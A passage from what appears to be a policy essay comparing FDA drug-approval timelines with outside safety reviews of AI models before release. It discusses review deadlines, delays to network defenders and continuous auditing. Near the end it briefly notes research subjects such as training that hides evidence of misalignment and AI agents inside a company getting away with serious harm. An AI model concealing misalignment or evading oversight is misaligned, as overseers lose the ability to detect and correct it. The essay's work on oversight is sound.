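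No published account shows a voluntary outside review causing a halt in training in 2026. This offers some reassurance to developers who fear that admitting evaluators will stop their work, but it should worry anyone who wants evaluators to be able to stop dangerous work.

### The drug agency's clock

A licensing regulator can impose far longer waits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Since a 1992 law, companies have helped pay for reviews, and the FDA has accepted target times in return. It now aims to decide 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority applications within six. Priority applications are for drugs that would be a significant improvement. For entirely new drugs, the target time starts only after a 60-day check of the application, so the full wait is about 12 months for a standard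 application and eight for a priority one. At Epoch's median, the top-ranked AI model would change about six times in ten months.

The comparison understates the delay from drug regulation, because the FDA's review begins after years of clinical trials. But a drug's chemistry stays the same during the review, while OpenAI changed the configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days after SecureBio received the model.

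FDA review used to take much longer. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that a larger share of drugs approved after the 1992 law were later withdrawn for safety reasons than of those approved before it, although the size of the difference depended on which years it compared. Few drugs are withdrawn, so a handful of cases can change the rate considerably.

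*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. The benefits of speed clearly outweigh the risks in these estimates, but the estimate of harm leaves out drugs that injure people and stay on sale with a stronger warning.

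Review deadlines may also have done some harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, it is plausible that reviewers short of time resolve their remaining doubts in the applicant's favour.

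Adding staff can therefore shorten a review with less risk than tightening the deadline. For AI, a fixed limit of 30 days would be safer if the clock stopped whenever the developer changed the model's safeguards or supplied important evidence late. Under that rule, AISI would have had time to test the final version of GPT-5.5, and developers would have a reason to submit the finished version at the start.

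### Whether a review must hold up the release

OpenAI objected in June that the government's process could keep its best tools from developers, businesses, international partners and network defenders. It asked that such government access not become a permanent standard. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

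The concern that delay hurts defenders is well founded. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps a hospital repair them, and delaying its release leaves them unrepaired for longer. Open models have trailed closed ones in hacking skill by only a few months, so a review as long as the FDA's could let attackers download an equally skilled open model before defenders were allowed to use the closed one. A review of a few weeks makes this much less likely.

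Giving a new model to defenders first also shortens their wait, as the vetted release of GPT-5.6 did for the partners on the list. A small hospital or a foreign bank is unlikely to be on such a list, so Altman's complaint about who chooses the customers is fair. The government could answer it by publishing the criteria and letting any organisation apply. Nobody has measured how much defensive work or how much damage the 11-day delay prevented.

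Reviewers can also study a company's practices continuously, without delaying each model's release. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 during METR's 11 weeks of work there. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three subjects for such work: whether training hides evidence of misalignment, whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Reviewers don't have to wait for a release date to study any of these, and all three concern dangers that may arise well before a release.

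Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture and decision-making, and software would monitor changes in the models customers use. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.

Continuous review can't replace tests of the finished model. SecureBio found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra by testing that model, and even an auditor who knew OpenAI's procedures perfectly might not have suspected them. But evaluators can rerun existing tests in days and check repairs in a few more. A developer could release the model on schedule unless those tests revealed a serious fault or a large jump in dangerous skill. Slower inquiries would continue through the release, and the developer could still restrict the model in response to their findings if it had not published the weights.
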